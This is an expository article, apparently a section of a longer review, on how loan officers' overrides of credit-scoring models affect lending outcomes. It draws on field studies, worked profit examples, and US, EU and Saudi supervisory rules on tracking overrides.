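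Costello, Down and Mehta published the journal version in 2020 as *Machine plus man*, keeping the main result of lower credit risk and higher orders. Its abstract says the effects were stronger for borrowers without social media accounts and in competitive markets, but omits the draft's warning that credit risk got worse where suppliers competed. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that competition made discretion more useful in every respect. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a later study of small-business lending, also links officers' contribution to profit with their use of soft information.

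### Human checks at LendingClub

An officer might improve on a model even without private information, by reading the same facts differently. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) claim to have found this at the online lender LendingClub, which checked, or "verified", some borrowers after its algorithm had assessed them. Using data from 2007 to 2020, they compared verified and unverified borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The part of the rate that Woo and colleagues attribute to human reviewers also helped to predict default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

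Higher rates can themselves cause defaults. To separate this effect from good judgement, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding, which could move interest rates for reasons unrelated to any particular borrower's risk. They conclude that the reviewers were mostly identifying riskier people. They also think some of the rate increase was caution, since a reviewer may fear undercharging a bad borrower more than overcharging a good one. If each point of undercharging is three times as bad for him as a point of overcharging, his best choice is a rate he thinks has a 75% chance of being high enough, which will usually be above his middle estimate of the right rate.

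The study depends heavily on how LendingClub chose whom to verify. Its abstract describes the selection as random, which would make the comparison close to an experiment, but the poster at one point calls it only "quasi-random". According to the poster, LendingClub picked some borrowers at random even when no review was required, which implies that it verified others for a reason. For example, an applicant whose stated income looked implausible for her job might have been more likely both to face a check and to default. Matching removes differences in the recorded credit profile, but not in whatever else prompted the check.

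LendingClub's public data don't resolve the problem. *FedIncome* (2026), which uses the same loan book, explains that LendingClub confirmed some borrowers' income with documents such as pay stubs, verified only the source of income for others, and did not verify the rest. These labels don't separate random checks from required ones. They also cover only income checks, and the person who checks a pay stub may have no say over the interest rate. The "human" adjustment is inferred from differences between similar borrowers, not taken from a record of a reviewer changing a price.

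If reviewers did change rates, it may have been because the documents gave them facts that the algorithm lacked. That would support the case for human checks, but not the claim that people and the algorithm read the same information differently. LendingClub could settle much of this by releasing a list of the random checks, with each borrower's rate before and after. *Second Opinions* was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning but has not yet been published in a journal, and it makes a stronger claim about cause and effect than the evidence for random selection supports. The checks are also changing. In December 2025, McDonald reported in *LendingClub streamlines document verification to seconds with AI* that the company was using AI to verify documents.

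### When the past stops being a guide

*Models behaving badly*, a paper in the Review of Finance, uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate *model risk*, the danger that a model does not suit new conditions. A café with an excellent record could lose nearly all its customers in a week, and its credit score would not change at first. A loan officer walking past would see that the café was closed.

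*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting of US car loans before and after the pandemic began. Lenders did not assign applications at random, but the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are very similar, so Khoei could attribute a difference in their defaults to the method of underwriting. There was no significant difference before the pandemic, but after it began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Lenders that relied entirely on automation also did worse than those that used both methods, particularly with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores.

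The human underwriters responded to the shock by lending less, for shorter periods and against a smaller share of the car's value. Khoei argues that they also expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries and put less trust in credit scores, which looked too good because many borrowers were allowed to postpone payments. The randomized car-loan experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, in which the machine did better, did not include a shock like this.

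The comparison favours people less than it first appears to. Smaller loans are easier to repay, so defaults could fall even if the underwriters were no better at choosing borrowers. Once managers had recognised the danger, they could have made the same cuts to loan sizes by changing the automated system's limits. Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to those underwritten by people, which may have caused some of the extra defaults. Khoei measured defaults, not profits, so the comparison does not rule out that the underwriters were too cautious and gave up profitable lending.

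Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more applications to people once the pandemic began, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis therefore has to pay for it in ordinary years, even though Khoei found that it made no significant difference to defaults in those years.

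## The case for judging the whole decision system

The car lender's machine did better than its underwriters, and suppliers who could adjust a model's credit lines did better than suppliers who couldn't. Another bank can't tell from either result how well its own model and officers would do together. Some researchers therefore argue that a lender should judge its whole decision system by adding up the results of all its final decisions. Tian Lu, who studies lending at Arizona State University, told ASU News that errors can come from the model, the person or the interaction between them. If so, a bank with a more accurate model could make worse loans than a bank with a weaker one.

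### The same model with two sets of officers

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The model approves 700 of them, of whom 35 would default, and declines 300, of whom 60 would default. A repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 and a default loses it 6,000. If the bank follows the model every time, 665 loans earn 665,000, the other 35 lose 210,000, and the bank makes 455,000.

Now the bank lets its officers override the model. They approve 50 of the applicants the model declined and decline 40 of those it approved. The bank's profit depends on how many applicants in each group would default.

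| | Model alone | Officers choose well | Officers choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters among the 50 low-side overrides | none made | 4 | 10 |
| Defaulters among the 40 high-side overrides | none made | 8 | 2 |
| Loans granted | 700 | 710 | 710 |
| Loans that default | 35 | 31 | 43 |
| Profit | 455,000 | 493,000 | 409,000 |

The last column shows what officers with no skill would achieve on average. One in five of the declined applicants would default, so 50 picked at random would include about 10 defaulters. One in twenty of the approved applicants would default, so 40 picked at random would include about 2.

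If the officers turn away *a* defaulters whom the model approved and let in *b* whom it declined, they change profit by 10,000 + 7,000 × (*a* − *b*). The 10,000 comes from the officers approving ten more people than they decline when they overrule the model, each of whom would bring in 1,000 if everyone repaid. The 7,000 is the difference between the 1,000 the bank earns from a borrower who repays and the 6,000 it loses on one who defaults. The skilled officers turn away 8 defaulters and let in 4, which adds 38,000 to profit. The unskilled officers turn away 2 and let in 10, which reduces profit by 46,000.

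The model's accuracy is the same at both banks, since the officers don't change its scores. Officers at both banks also override the model at the same rates, approving 16.7% of the people it declines and declining 5.7% of the people it approves. A manager who looked only at the model's test results and the number of overrides would miss the 84,000 difference in the banks' profits.

Suppose the bank with the skilled officers then buys a better model. It also approves 700 applicants, but only 30 of them would default, so on its own it would earn the bank 490,000, which is 35,000 more than the old model would alone. If the officers trust the new model so much that they stop overriding it, the bank earns that 490,000, which is 3,000 less than it earned before. If they keep correcting the model as well as they used to, the bank earns more than before. The bank can't find out which will happen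 by testing the model alone, because the result depends on how its officers respond to it.

Officers also cost money. The skilled ones add 38,000 across 1,000 applications, or 38 per application. If the bank spends more than that to have an officer read a file, it would do better to use the old model alone, or to send the officers only the files in which they are most likely to find a mistake.

### Errors that arise between the model and the officer

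Some mistakes happen only because a person and a model work on the same case. The model's 12% estimate for the café owner already reflects her missed payments. An officer who sees them in her file and marks her down again counts them twice. Neither the officer nor the model would have done this alone. Another such mistake is *automation bias*, which means following a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. An officer who would have noticed an implausible income when working alone may miss it because the screen already shows "approve".

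An officer can also affect the recommendation before the model makes it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, warned about this in its guidance for examiners, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The OCC was concerned with discrimination: staff might describe an applicant's information subjectively before entering it, or help one applicant improve her qualifications but not another. Suppose the café's officer enters a hopeful figure for next year's sales, and the model approves the loan. He accepts the recommendation, so the bank's records show no override, although his judgement decided the case.

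A bank's losses also depend on which borrowers accept its offers. The same OCC guidance describes banks that offer credit to everyone within a range of scores. Losses can far exceed the forecast even though the borrowers at each score repay about as the model predicted, because the weaker borrowers in the range accept more often. For example, a bank might send offers to two groups of equal size, with default risks of 2% and 10%. If it expects the same number from each group to accept, it will expect 6% of the loans to default. But if 100 people from the safer group and 300 from the riskier group accept, 8% of the loans will default, even though the model was right about both groups.

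### Showing loan evaluators the model's reasons

The evidence in the previous two sections mostly compares a model with people, or more discretion with less. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested people and an algorithm on loan applications, both together and separately. Their field experiment had four scenarios, which varied whether the human evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied between scenarios.

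The algorithm was already highly accurate, according to Lu's interview, so an evaluator who followed it would usually have been right. The benefit came from relatively few corrections, which mainly reduced wrongful declines without significantly increasing bad approvals. How much this is worth depends on the lender's goals. In the 1,000-applicant example, the bank would have to prevent six wrongful declines to make up for one bad approval.

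Wang and colleagues found that disagreement had a large and nonlinear effect, so the benefit did not simply grow with the number of disagreements. Lu said that too much disagreement made decisions worse. This is unsurprising because officers probably begin with the declined applicants they feel surest about. In the example, the first 50 contain 4 defaulters and add 22,000 to profit. If the next 50 contain 9 defaulters, approving them loses 13,000, and if the 50 after that contain 11, the bank loses another 27,000. Overriding all 150 declines would then lose the bank 18,000, even though the officers chose better than chance in the first two batches and hardly worse than chance in the last.

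A more surprising result of the experiment is that differences between people and the algorithm led to more disagreement but did not make the joint decisions better. This is surprising because an evaluator who reasons differently from a model might be expected to make different mistakes, and so to be a useful check on it. But an officer who dislikes lending to restaurants, for example, will often disagree with the model, and his dislike doesn't help him find its mistakes. A lender therefore can't assume that an independent-minded officer will improve on its model.

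The useful disagreements tended to come from what Wang and colleagues call the algorithm's *self-contradiction*. Lu described cases in which the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another or with the applicant's case. Suppose a model declines the café owner and lists her low debts and long trading history among the main factors. An officer might wonder why two points in her favour led to a refusal. In the experiment, contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree and helped them do so when the algorithm was wrong. Evaluators who saw the rationale did not override the algorithm much more often than the others, but they chose their overrides better.

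Here the officer contributes by recognising a contradiction in the model's reasoning, which, unlike the café visit, doesn't require him to know anything about the borrower that the model lacks. If a bank can define such contradictions precisely enough, software could find them too, and either send those files to a person or help the developers fix the model. Lu recommends highlighting the signals that help staff to spot a mismatch. As software gets better at finding contradictions, the lender has less need for an officer to notice them, although it may still need one to decide what to do about them.

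The experiment varied the information and the disclosure of the algorithm's rationale. It did not compare evaluators who had been told to be sceptical with evaluators who hadn't. But ASU News, the university's news site, reported that officers did better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, which could mislead a bank that wanted to copy the experiment. A bank that urged its staff to challenge the model would be trying something the experiment didn't test, and might get the excessive disagreement that made decisions worse.

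### When explanations help, and when they don't

A related experiment suggests that showing the model's reasons isn't enough by itself. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, varying the amount of information, whether people took part in the decision, and whether the machine explained its recommendation. People didn't improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only an explanation. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine's decisions alone.

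Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted people to reconsider. An explanation drew attention to a feature of the application, and people then connected it with other facts they had overlooked, some of which could correct the machine's mistake. An officer who learns that the café's falling sales lowered the model's rating might go back to the file and notice that the fall began in the month the road closed. He needs the explanation to know where to look and a detailed enough file to find something there, which would explain why neither was enough alone.

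The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps. A test of the model alone would miss this effect, because it came from how people used the model's output. This doesn't show that human review always makes lending fairer. A gap between men and women can shrink because the lender treats one group better or the other worse, and another lender's staff might have biases that the model lacks.

A lower default rate is also an incomplete measure of success, because a lender can reduce defaults by refusing people. In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose the officers approve nobody the model declined and turn away 40 people it approved, of whom 4 would default and 36 would repay. The default rate falls from 5% to 4.7%, but profit also falls, from 455,000 to 443,000. System value has risen on one goal and fallen on the other, so the lender needs to choose its goals before it can decide whether the officers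 helped.

Lu and Zhang also wrote *The Power of Disagreement*, with a third author. The two papers' experiments support each other, but a similar result from another research team, studying another kind of lender, would make the case considerably stronger. Microloans are small, and the people who evaluate them have little time for each one. A banker who spends two weeks on a company's accounts may already do the rethinking that the explanations prompted.

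### The wider record of people working with AI

Research outside lending gives less reason for optimism. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour of 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations, but it did better than people alone. So a hospital or bank that added AI to its existing staff would usually see an improvement, though it might have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI.

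The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to make decisions, as loan officers do, while tasks such as writing showed more promise. Combining people and AI also worked better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are better at a task than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to ignore it.

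This pattern is discouraging for lenders, because combinations tended to lose when the model did better than people, as it did in the car-loan experiment and in Liu's study of small businesses. The meta-analysis also found no clear benefit from AI explanations. That fits Lu and Zhang's finding that explanations alone had no effect, but it leaves open whether explanations help when people also have a detailed file to check them against.

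The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it describes how people worked with older systems. Newer AI makes fewer mistakes, so a person has fewer to correct and may find the remaining ones harder to notice. Results also varied widely around the average, and the experiments covered many subjects other than credit. The meta-analysis gives a lender good reason not to assume that adding a person will help, but the lender can't use it to predict what will happen in its own branches.

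In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists different kinds of help. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, and did not allow for how far the two relied on the same evidence, which is the double counting described above. If loan officers behave the same way, a bank might gain more from giving them better files than a better score.

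A bank may have reasons to involve people even when they don't improve the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on investment advice with a large European savings bank. Giving a human banker the final say did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it than advice from AI alone, especially on riskier investments. As a result, they ended up better off. Yang and colleagues think customers followed the joint advice more often because they liked having a human involved, since they did not seem to think the advice was better. A loan applicant might likewise accept a smaller amount more readily if an officer explained it. But a person's involvement could also persuade customers to follow bad advice.

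### Limits of a single measure

Critics of judging the system as a whole can point out that its total profit doesn't show what to fix. If the bank's profit on 1,000 applications falls from 493,000 last year to 409,000 this year, the model may have got worse, the officers may have become careless, or the local factory may have closed. To find out why profit fell, the bank would need to test the model separately and compare the overrides with the decisions they replaced. A supporter can accept this, because a bank can judge the system by its total profit and still test its parts.

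The total is also noisy. If officers picked 50 of the declined applicants at random, usually between 5 and 15 of them would default. Each extra default lowers profit by 7,000, so luck alone could change profit by 70,000 from one batch of applications to the next, nearly twice what the skilled officers added. A bank that rewarded or dismissed officers based on one such batch would often make the wrong choice. It needs many more overrides, or several years of them, and by then the officers and the model may have changed.

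Another difficulty is responsibility. Lu argues that accountability rests with the entire decision system and not only with the algorithm. Taken literally, that could make it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility, since the developer and the officer can blame each other. Lu's practical advice avoids much of this problem by asking lenders to state who has the authority to decide, set rules for when staff may override a recommendation, and regularly review how overrides affect both kinds of mistake.

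### What US bank supervisors ask lenders to check

Supervisors have long recognised that a bank's model and its staff can both fail. The OCC wrote in its 1997 guidance that a bank using both a scoring model and human judgement should regularly confirm that both are valid. It also asked banks to sort overrides by reason. *Policy* overrides follow a special rule set by management for certain applications. *Informational* overrides rely on facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank. *Intuitive* overrides rely on gut feeling. Banks were to measure how each kind performed and phase out overrides they couldn't show to be effective. This is close to what supporters of the decision-system view want. It would have let a bank keep the café override while stopping an officer's hunches.

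The OCC also wanted banks to set a maximum override rate. It defined the low-side rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves, and the high-side rate as the share of those above it whom the bank declines. In the example, these rates are 16.7% and 5.7%. A 10% limit on low-side overrides would have restrained the skilled officers as much as the unskilled ones. The OCC's reason for a limit was that too many overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model. That is sensible if a bank doesn't know whether its overrides work, but less so if it does.

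A bank can easily make even its override rates look better. Some banks sent every applicant with a score between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and said such a bank should use 210 as the cut-off. The figures would then show how accurate people and the scorecard were on marginal applicants, whom both are most likely to get wrong.

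In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The guidance covered all kinds of bank models. The agencies asked banks to *validate* each model, which means checking that it works as intended. The three parts of validation were examining the model's design, monitoring it in use, and comparing its output with what happened. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. As part of monitoring, they were expected to study the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides turned out.

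The 2011 guidance treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the bank should revise or rebuild the model. This is sometimes right. If officers keep approving cafés because of temporary road closures, the bank could add closures to the model's data and save the officers' time. But it can't do that with a supplier's remark on the phone. There, successful overrides are a reason to keep good officers, and rebuilding the model might achieve little.

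The same guidance noted that people who use a model are less likely to challenge its output when the output benefits them. An officer whose pay depends on lending volume has a strong reason to dispute the model's declines and little reason to question its approvals. In the 1,000-applicant example, the model's 35 bad approvals lose the bank 210,000. Officers who only argue for more lending will prevent none of that loss, however good they are at finding wrongful declines.

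On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, now SR 26-2, still recommends that banks examine a model's design, monitor it and compare its output with real outcomes. It repeats the warning that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and encourages developers to listen to the people who use their models. But it no longer contains the word "override". It discusses the risks of several models interacting but has no similar passage on models interacting with staff. It also drops the annual review and lets banks decide how often to validate a model based on its purpose and the circumstances.

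The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The withdrawal removed the definitions of the override rates, the sorting of overrides by reason, and the explicit request to validate human judgement alongside the score. Banks can still do all of this, and careful ones probably will, but they will now find much less about overrides in federal model-risk guidance. The new guidance is written for models in general, so such details may have seemed to belong elsewhere.

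The new guidance is also narrower and less strict. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance's definition of a model excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A scorecard counts as a model, but a rule that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy probably doesn't, even if it turns down more applicants than the scorecard. A bank could therefore validate everything the guidance calls a model and still leave a large part of its lending process unchecked.

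The guidance leaves out generative AI, but the agencies also said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use it. Legal 500 advises banks to find out whether a person can override each AI tool that affects lending and whether the bank tracks those overrides. Overrides are harder to track for a drafted memo than for a score. An officer who rewrites two paragraphs about the café's prospects has departed from the software's output, but the bank has no obvious way to count this as an override or to follow how it turned out.

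### Overridden ratings in the European Union

European Union law is more specific about overrides, though it concerns how banks rate borrowers rather than the decision to lend. With their supervisor's permission, large banks can use their own models to rate borrowers, and the ratings help determine how much capital each bank must hold against possible losses. An officer who moves a company from a weaker rating to a stronger one has overridden the model, even if the bank would have made the loan anyway. The change may also reduce the capital the bank needs, which gives the bank a reason to welcome generous overrides.

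Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, passed in 2013, requires these banks to set out when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the loans with overridden ratings perform, including the results of particular individuals. A bank could discover that the loans one officer upgrades are usually repaid while those another upgrades often default, which an average across all officers would hide. But an individual may make only a few overrides a year, so a run of defaults could easily be due to chance.

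Article 174 adds that a bank using a statistical model must supplement it with human judgement that takes account of relevant information the model doesn't use, and must document how it combines the two. EU law thus treats the combination as something a bank has to design. Unlike the US guidance, these rules are binding, but they apply only to banks that use their own ratings to calculate capital, so a small lender with a bought-in scorecard may not be covered.

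The Saudi central bank (SAMA) has similar rules. In *5.3 Overrides*, SAMA tells banks to identify overrides, track their performance separately, and monitor cases in which staff changed the model's inputs or excluded some of its variables. This rule and the EU's both cover the officer who enters a hopeful sales figure for the café. He influences the rating as much as if he had changed it afterwards, but the bank can detect this only if it keeps the original figure.

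This kind of tracking works best for overrides that lead to a loan, because refused applicants have no repayments to track. In the 1,000-applicant example, the skilled officers refuse 32 people who would have repaid. None of them will appear in the bank's figures unless it finds a way to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid.

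## When overrides improve on the model and when they do not

Whether an override helps the lender depends largely on why the loan officer made it. Loan officers at one Chinese lender left written comments that make their reasons unusually easy to study.

### A lender that brought its officers back

The lender, based in Zhejiang province, makes loans to small-business owners. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, an April 2026 draft by Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao, describes three stages in the lender's history. Loan officers judged applications from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say over the model's recommendations. It did this partly because a new limit on interest rates, 24% for this company, meant that the model could no longer make up for high risk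 by charging more. Another reason was competition, which pushed the company towards a wider range of small businesses, where it expected soft information to matter more.

A customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form. The model, which uses more than 20,000 variables, then recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the file at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer then decides whether to approve the loan, sets the terms, and has to write down his reasons and anything new he has learned. An approved borrower gets a credit line and draws on it as needed.

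Xia Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended declining 61% of them, so most of these loans were low-side overrides. The officers also gave more generous terms than the model recommended. On average, they lent about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months to repay instead of 17.

The 61% is the share of approved loans that were overrides, whereas the low-side override rate, as US supervisors used to define it, is the share of the model's declines that officers overrode. If officers turned down 39 applicants whom the model had also declined for every 100 loans they approved, they overrode 61 of the model's 100 declines, or 61%. If they turned down 339, they overrode 61 of 400, or about 15%. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information on refused applicants,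 so the researchers could not calculate this rate. The company told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves, so the study provides almost no evidence about high-side overrides.

The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned about 13,150 yuan per loan, compared with 12,110 under the model's recommendations. Profit was 9% higher, on credit lines that were 27% larger. The officers lowered profit on about 43% of the loans. Their average contribution was only 0.2% of the amount drawn, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, so on many loans they raised or lowered profit by much more than the average.

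The way this company collects debts probably made low-side overrides safer than they would be at other lenders. If a borrower doesn't pay, staff call and visit, and may contact relatives and business partners to shame the borrower into paying before the company sues. The company usually recovers at least the money it lent. If the café owner's bank lost only as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the bank would break even at a 50% risk of default instead of 10%, and many more low-side overrides would be profitable. The profit figures also leave out the harm this kind of collection does to borrowers and their families.

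### Soft information, personal ties and tiredness

Earlier researchers mostly had to guess when officers were using soft information. They relied on indirect measures such as the distance between lender and borrower, as Miao Liu noted when discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man* at a conference. Xia Chen and colleagues had the officers' own comments. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Like the café's road closure, the renovation was a temporary cause that could make a borrower look riskier than she is.

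The table shows how the officers' contribution to profit differed when each condition was present, in percentage points of the amount drawn. One point is 1,000 yuan for every 100,000 yuan drawn. Estimates in parentheses were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
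| Comment covers business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
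| Officer is behind on approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests data the model already used | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | (−0.00) | −0.60 |
| Approval came near a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |

Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, which the researchers attributed to leniency. A shared background might have helped officers learn about these borrowers, but any benefit was too small to make up for the harm. Random assignment kept officers from choosing applicants from home, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, if most of the officers came from one province, the result could partly reflect something about that province's borrowers.

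Targets had a similar effect. The company showed approvals in real time on a large screen so that officers could compare themselves with their colleagues. An officer counted as behind if he had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time of day in the previous week. Officers also did worse when the customer officer worked in a remote province. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to make sure they describe applicants honestly, and these visits probably happen less often when the journey is long.

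The largest effect in the table concerns borrowers with loans from other lenders. Xia Chen and colleagues see it as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the model should be better at weighing several debts at once and the officers should know this. One officer told them, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But a borrower with other lenders can also shop around, so an officer may have cut the rate to win her business. Costello and colleagues found that discretion in trade credit increased risk among customers with many suppliers, and they attributed this to competition. Training might reduce algorithm aversion, but if competition is the cause, the lender has to decide how much profit to give up to gain a customer.

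The results for peak hours and holidays suggest that tired officers make worse changes. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found a similar pattern at a large US credit union, where using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. It also led to worse loans when the officers had previously worked in sales, or when officer and borrower were both men. Soft information is easy to misread, and a rushed officer may accept a story about a road closure that he would otherwise have checked.

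Some of these findings depend on how the researchers estimated the model's profit. When they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's limits wherever those limits allowed, all three signs of agency problems (shared provinces, remote areas and pressure to approve) still mattered, but only two of the five signs of soft information did. The evidence that private interests make overrides worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information makes them better.

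The lender cannot use any of these conditions to tell whether a particular override is a mistake. The researchers' slides for *The Value of Man in AI + Man* show that statistical models using one condition at a time, along with the month, the industry and the officer, explained only 1% to 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contribution. Over thousands of loans, a lender could use the results to decide how to pay its staff or distribute their work, but it would make many errors if it blocked every override by an officer from the borrower's province.

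### Paying officers for loan quality

On July 1, 2024, the company began evaluating officers on two equally weighted measures: the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. Before then, it had not formally considered loan quality. The table's last two columns compare the first half of 2024, before the change, with the second half.

Sharing a home province with the borrower did much less harm in the second half of the year, and the penalty for remote areas also shrank. Comments about family support were associated with larger gains. These changes make sense if officers who would suffer from a default became less willing to do favours and more careful about what applicants told them. But pressure to keep up with colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of each officer's evaluation.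 The signs of algorithm aversion and tiredness also got worse. An officer who will be blamed for defaults may want to check everything himself, which takes time and makes him rely less on the model.

The company didn't keep any officers on the old system for comparison, so something else may have caused these changes. At roughly the same time, it separated the loan officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers. One executive had managed both. Loan officers may have done fewer favours because their boss no longer had to bring in business.

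There is better evidence that paying for volume leads to riskier lending. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a controlled experiment in which a company moved officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Originations rose by 31%, loans became 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Officers also gained more influence over which loans went through. Greater human influence can therefore reflect officers' pay incentives, whether or not they have useful information.

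In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan 2026), people acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided explanations of them. They avoided explanations less when these appeared to be purely financial, so they probably did not want to learn that the AI penalised women or people who were not white. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when combining them with private information would have made their decisions more accurate. A bank that relies on officers to question the model's reasoning may have to require them to read the explanations.

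### A score the committee had not yet seen

People may also work differently simply because they know a model will assess the same case. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured business loans. Its borrowers have no audited accounts, so an officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables it serves at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. He then presents the application to a committee of himself, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee can't decide, it sends him back for more information or passes the application to a regional manager, whose basic salary is at least four times his.

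The bank had hired a consulting firm to build a credit score from its application files, which included officers' impressions, such as how well organised a business seemed. The score therefore summarised information the committee already had. It also came without a recommendation, so the committee had nothing to override.

In eight branches, over four months, a research assistant randomly placed each application in one of three groups just as the committee began to discuss it:

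- In the control group, the committee decided without the score.
- In the "score first" group, the committee saw the score before its discussion.
- In the "score later" group, the committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

The "score later" group makes it possible to distinguish the effect of information from the effect of incentives. If scores help only by informing people, a committee that hasn't yet seen the score should do no better than one that will never see it.

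Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. A score raised this by 4.6 percentage points, reducing undecided cases by about two-fifths. Committees also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application when they had a score, up from an average of 4.7 minutes. The additional time and decisions were concentrated in larger applications, which committees found harder to settle.

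In the "score later" group, most of the improvement came before anyone saw the score. The share of applications with a decision was 3.9 percentage points higher than in the control group at the provisional stage and 5.2 points higher at the end. Committees almost never reversed a provisional decision. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. For example, a member who expects a score may hesitate to exaggerate a friend's prospects, and may also be more willing to approve a difficult case, knowing they can point to the score if the borrower defaults. The experiment can't show which of these reasons mattered.

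A provisional decision may be easy to make because the committee can take it back. This, rather than the expectation of a score, could explain some of the early increase, although committees would then probably have changed their minds more often. The proportion of the increase that came early is also uncertain, since the difference between 3.9 and 5.2 points could be due to chance. However, the experiment may understate the total effect, because the gap between applications with and without scores had disappeared by the third month, apparently because committees had learned to work out the score for themselves.

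It is less clear whether the loans improved. Defaults did not differ significantly between the randomly assigned groups. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones and found a default rate about 1.2 percentage points lower, on a base of 9.5%, and higher returns. But they had not chosen the branches at random, and the evidence for lower defaults was weak. The total amount of lending stayed the same. The main benefit was that committees settled more cases themselves, which saved expensive managers' time without any visible loss of quality.

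A lender that allows overrides could copy the "score later" design. Each officer would record a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation, knowing that his manager would later compare the two. This should encourage careful work and make it harder for him to follow the model without thinking. The lender could also see how often he changes his mind after seeing the recommendation, and whether he is right to do so. However, he would have to study every file, including those the model could have handled alone.

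### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

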